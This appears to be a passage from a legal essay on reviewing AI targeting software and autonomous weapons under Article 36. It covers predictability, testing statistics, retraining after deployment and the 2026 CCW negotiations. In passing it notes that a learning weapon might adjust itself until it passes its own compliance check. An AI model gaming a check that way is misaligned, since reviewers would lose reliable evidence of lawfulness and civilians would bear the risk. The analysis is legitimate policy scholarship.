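Armies now use software that sorts through data and proposes targets for a whole headquarters, roughly as the alert does for one soldier. People then decide whether to attack those targets. Harrison Dinniss does not state in *Soldier 2.0* that the 2016 test applies to this software, so applying it here is an inference.

The software is not a weapon on that test, because a list of targets does not itself injure anyone. It is doubtful that it is a means of warfare. The drone interface qualified because it carries the command to fire, but a recommendation passes through several people before anyone uses force, so it is hard to say that the software delivers force "directly". The answer would change if engineers built the software into the weapon's own controls. Using the software is best classed as a method of warfare. If an army relies on it to produce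 the targets for its air campaign, that use is an integral part of offensive activity, and the army would have to review it.

Buchan reaches the same result more directly, because his definition of means is broad enough to cover Lavender, the Israeli program that marks suspected fighters. He also includes two other Israeli systems, Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. In his view, these systems count as means even though human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decision. He contrasts them with Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which detects a rocket, predicts where it will land and determines whether to intercept it. Because nothing interrupts the chain from detection to interception, he treats all of Iron Dome as a single weapon system.

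Whether a tool is reviewed can depend on how a state classifies it. Moulin's survey shows that national definitions differ widely. Germany defines means as any instruments that affect offensive or defensive capacities without being weapons themselves, which would cover Lavender. The British military manual treats means and weapons as much the same thing, and the French manual refers to weapons, projectiles and substances. A party to the Protocol with a narrow definition of means would still have to review the software as a method. The United States, which does not generally review methods, could skip the review unless the software was an integral part of a weapon.

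There is also a case for reviewing the method even where the software counts as a means. Israel often uses Lavender together with Where's Daddy?, reasoning that striking people at home is more effective than striking them in tunnels or bunkers. A reviewer who examined each program alone might find that one identifies fighters and the other finds addresses, but miss the danger to families that comes from using them together.

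### Whether an autonomous system is a weapon at all

Article 36 may seem a poor fit for a machine that needs no human decision after activation. Thompson Chengeta, whom Koecke cites, asked in the title of a 2017 article whether autonomous weapon systems are the subject of Article 36. The argument that they are not is that a fully autonomous system resembles a combatant more than a weapon. A soldier chooses the target for a rifle, so the legal assessment of the rifle covers only its effects, and the choice is assessed as the soldier's conduct. An autonomous system also chooses the target, so reviewing it as a weapon would apply a test for objects to something that does a soldier's job. A favourable result might then suggest that the law allows a machine to do that job.

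The reply is that an autonomous system remains equipment. Unlike a combatant, it has no legal duties and cannot be tried or punished. The state studies, develops, acquires and adopts it just as it does a missile, then decides where to send it and switches it on. The contrary view would also have the perverse result of exempting a weapon from review once its makers had removed enough human control.

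The reasoning in *Soldier 2.0* supports this reply, although Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner were writing about people. They excluded soldiers from the category of weapons because the offensive capability lies in the equipment, not because soldiers make decisions. An autonomous system is only equipment. Lin, Mehlman and Abney, who disagreed with them about soldiers, also had no doubt that autonomous robots are weapons.

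The combatant argument is stronger as a criticism of what reviewers usually examine. Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier's training and the commander's orders. But the state builds part of that choice into an autonomous system, so a review that covered only the gun and the ammunition would miss it.

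## Testing autonomous weapons and the demand for predictability

A reviewer examining the choices that engineers build into an autonomous weapon has to find out in advance what it will attack and in what circumstances. Harrison Dinniss has taken part in the debate on this problem, but little of her contribution is on record. In May 2015 the Swedish Defence University's International Law Centre (2015) announced that she and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI would moderate a public lecture by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who was to argue for a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2022 she took part in a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm, where 27 legal experts discussed how IHL applies to these weapons. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) thank her by name in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, but the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said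 what, and they take sole responsibility for the views in their report. No detailed text of her own on the predictability of autonomous weapons has been found.

### Where the law requires foresight

A review under Article 36 requires some predictability, although the article does not mention it. The review comes before anyone uses the weapon, so to apply the ban on indiscriminate weapons, the reviewer has to foresee whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. This is easy for a rifle, because the bullet goes roughly where the soldier points it. An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a set of characteristics. As Bruun and colleagues point out, the people who configure and launch it may not know exactly what it will hit, where or when.

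The commander also has to make a forecast. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If a commander launches a munition at six in the morning to search an empty valley for armoured vehicles for three hours, a column of refugees may be walking past the vehicles by eight. The commander has to foresee that at launch, or somebody has to be watching and able to call the munition back. The commander has to predict more when the search lasts longer or covers a wider area.

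According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that users must be able, within reason, to foresee and limit what an autonomous weapon does, and that they need some knowledge of how it works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States differ on how much knowledge is enough and how long before an attack users can make these judgements.

Some argue that a class of targets, such as one model of tank, can be a "specific military objective". Others argue that for an autonomous weapon the objective must be one particular target. On the first reading, the commander has to be confident that the munition will strike only tanks of that model and that the strikes will not do excessive harm to civilians nearby. On the second, the commander has to know which tank it will strike, which would rule out almost any system that searches for targets by itself. The first reading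 is more workable, but the second has some merit. A pilot sent to hunt for tanks also starts with only a class of targets, but can look at each one before firing.

A weapon can be indiscriminate and still predictable. The Slammer worm could not be aimed, but it was predictable in the sense that anyone who understood its code could foresee that it would attack addresses at random. A reviewer could therefore reject such a weapon with confidence. If a weapon is unpredictable, however, the reviewer cannot tell whether it would pass the test.

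### Predictable and reliable

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. If one in twenty old artillery shells fails to explode, the shells are unreliable but fairly predictable, because the gunners know the failure rate and roughly where the shells will land. A munition that circles over a district and dives on any radar matching its target profile may work perfectly every time, yet the commander may have no idea whether the next radar to switch on will be in an empty field or beside a hospital. Making the munition more reliable would not help, because it is already doing what its makers intended. Better intelligence about the district, a smaller search area or a shorter flight might help.

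Predictability and reliability depend on how a weapon is used as well as on the machine itself. A munition that targets radars is much easier to predict over open sea if the only radars there that match its target profile are on enemy warships. Reliability also depends on the task and the user. An operator who knows that a sensor confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk will get better results from it than one who doesn't.

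How often a system attacks the wrong target depends on where it is used as well as on its error rates. Suppose a system recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a road with ten tanks and no other traffic, it would attack about ten tanks. If a thousand civilian vehicles were also on the road, it would attack about ten of those too, so about half of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. A reviewer might approve the system for the first situation but would surely refuse it for the second.

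### What tests can establish

It takes a lot of testing to establish even those error rates. If a hypothetical system makes a mistake in 1% of cases, it has about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 independent tests without one. A reviewer who sees 300 tests without a mistake can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake. If one mistake occurs, supporting the 1% figure takes about 470 tests instead of 300. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, an army that used the system 10,000 times could expect about ten mistakes.

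These results hold only for conditions like those in the tests. If the tester wants the 1% assurance for each combination of ten types of terrain, three levels of light and four kinds of weather, the 120 combinations require 36,000 tests. Varying the angle of view or the number of civilians nearby would require even more. The tests also have to be independent, because showing the same software the same scene 300 times may reveal little more than showing it once.

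Battlefields differ from test ranges in ways that testers may not think of. Tanks on a range are usually intact and in plain view, but in a war they may be burnt out, under netting or parked inside a barn. Image-recognition software can also learn to rely on something that happened to appear with the target in its training pictures. If most of the tanks in those pictures stood on churned mud, the software might partly be recognising mud, and tests on the same muddy range would not reveal this.

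The calculation depends on situations arising in war about as often as they did in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to make the ones that cause failures more common. If a certain pattern of paint makes the system ignore a tank, a failure that was rare in testing becomes common once the enemy discovers the pattern. Some enemies might even try to make the system attack civilians to discredit the army using it. Testers can hire a team to play the enemy, which will find some of the weaknesses, but no number of trials can give a failure rate against tactics that nobody has invented yet.

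Simulation is the obvious way to do enough tests, since computers can run thousands of encounters without live fire. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned in March 2026 against relying on "realistic simulations" for testing and evaluation. Caution is justified because a simulation contains only the difficulties its designers put into it. But simulation may be the only way to test situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd of civilians running across the line of fire. A reviewer could reasonably accept simulated results if engineers had checked the simulation against live trials in some of the same conditions.

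### Updates and learning after deployment

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. As with malware, a small edit can change what a weapon attacks, so the state has to decide which updates need a new review. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 2*, the ICRC advises focusing on modifications that alter a system's function or effects. That is sensible, but difficult to apply to software that engineers retrain on new data. Retraining can adjust millions of internal values at once, and nobody can tell from those values which behaviour has changed. The engineers may have to repeat the tests to find out whether the change was big enough to require a review.

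A software update has a release date, and a lawyer can hold it back, but a system that keeps learning in the field changes without anyone deciding to change it. If fifty drones learn separately, after a month the army may have fifty slightly different weapons, none of them identical to the one the lawyer approved.

Repeating the review in the field has legal as well as practical limits. Article 36 requires the state itself to decide before the weapon is used. If a drone learns something in the morning and attacks in the afternoon, there is no time for 3,000 tests, and the unit that operates it is unlikely to have the authority to decide on the state's behalf. An automatic check could run after every change and disable the weapon if the weapon failed. This would catch gross faults, but somebody would still have to make the legal judgement, using the result only as evidence. That evidence becomes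 weaker if the system adjusts itself until it passes the same check.

States can avoid most of these difficulties by freezing the software that recognises and selects targets before the weapon enters service. Engineers can then collect data from the field, retrain the software at home and submit the result for review as a modification. The system could still learn things that have little bearing on the law, such as how to save fuel in a headwind. This slows adaptation, and an army losing drones to a new kind of decoy will be tempted to use retrained software without waiting for the review.

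Government lawyers now also compare their methods for reviewing autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* lists themes from states' submissions, including modifications that require a new review and the independence of the reviewers. Experts at a meeting the Australian Defence Force held in Sydney in March 2023 refined these themes into a list of elements of good practice.

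Experts from eight states, including Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, attended a second Sydney meeting in April 2024. The University of Queensland published the report, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Renato Wolf, Lauren Sanders and colleagues. Its opening summary, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2024) in *Weapons*, lists eight themes. One is the difference between legal review as a process and legal review as an outcome. A single decision may suit a bomb that stays the same for thirty years, but software that changes every few months needs something closer to ongoing review. Other themes are the security of the systems and the role of industry, which matters because the manufacturer often holds much of the test data.

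The report describes the participants as a community of like-minded states and practitioners, so their discussions indicate what careful reviewers do but little about everyone else. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that participants at a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, again spent the first day on national practice.

### Whether to ban unpredictable weapons

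The ICRC supports legal reviews but does not think they are enough. Since 2021 it has called for an express ban on autonomous weapons whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. Its main reason is that such weapons are likely to be indiscriminate.

In a working paper for talks in Geneva that began in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to military objectives "by nature". A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, but a school becomes one only through its use or a similar circumstance. Both proposals would make the weapons easier to predict. An enemy tank will probably still be a lawful target three hours after launch, but soldiers using a school may have left by then, and a fighter can surrender or be wounded within seconds.

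Others have more confidence in the existing law. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a properly conducted review can keep inherently unlawful systems out of service and restrict the rest where they cannot "predictably and reliably comply" with IHL. A state might, for example, approve a weapon for the open sea but forbid its use in towns. They acknowledge that reviewers lack standard methods. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* objects that the ICRC's advocacy of new prohibitions has overshadowed its role as guardian of existing law.

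The best argument for the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict seems to be that it would settle cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The existing rule on indiscriminate weapons already prohibits a weapon so unpredictable that nobody can direct it or limit its effects. But that rule covers weapons that "cannot" be directed at a military objective, and after 300 tests without error in conditions unlike those of the coming war, a reviewer may be unable to say either that the weapon can be directed at one or that it cannot. A cautious state would refuse the weapon, a less cautious one would field it, and both could claim to have followed the rule. Under the ICRC's ban, that uncertainty would itself be a reason to refuse the weapon.

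The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Bruun and colleagues report continuing debate about whether unpredictability can be a criterion for prohibition, partly because several states argue that the assessment often depends on context. The ICRC's wording partly answers this objection, since it covers how forces use a weapon as well as how it is designed, but it does not specify how much testing is enough. Bruun and colleagues recommend that states work through specific scenarios together, which would at least show whether they disagree about the law or are only assuming different facts.

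### The 2026 Review Conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the rules on booby-traps. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems did most of the drafting. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The wording was provisional, on the understanding that no part was agreed until the whole text was.

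In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots asked for language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability to be restored to the draft, arguing that nobody can adequately understand a system's effects without these qualities. The group working on the draft adopted its final report, including elements for a possible instrument, by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

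The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, and nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Early on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

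The most detailed account of the bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was still to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. The final mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

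Løvold reports that delegates had argued earlier in the week over whether the instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". An instrument that only codified the law could spell out the foresight that Articles 36, 51 and 57 already require of reviewers and commanders. But a rule barring states from fielding a weapon until they can show that its effects are predictable would probably count as new law, and Russia or the United States could veto it under the consensus rule.
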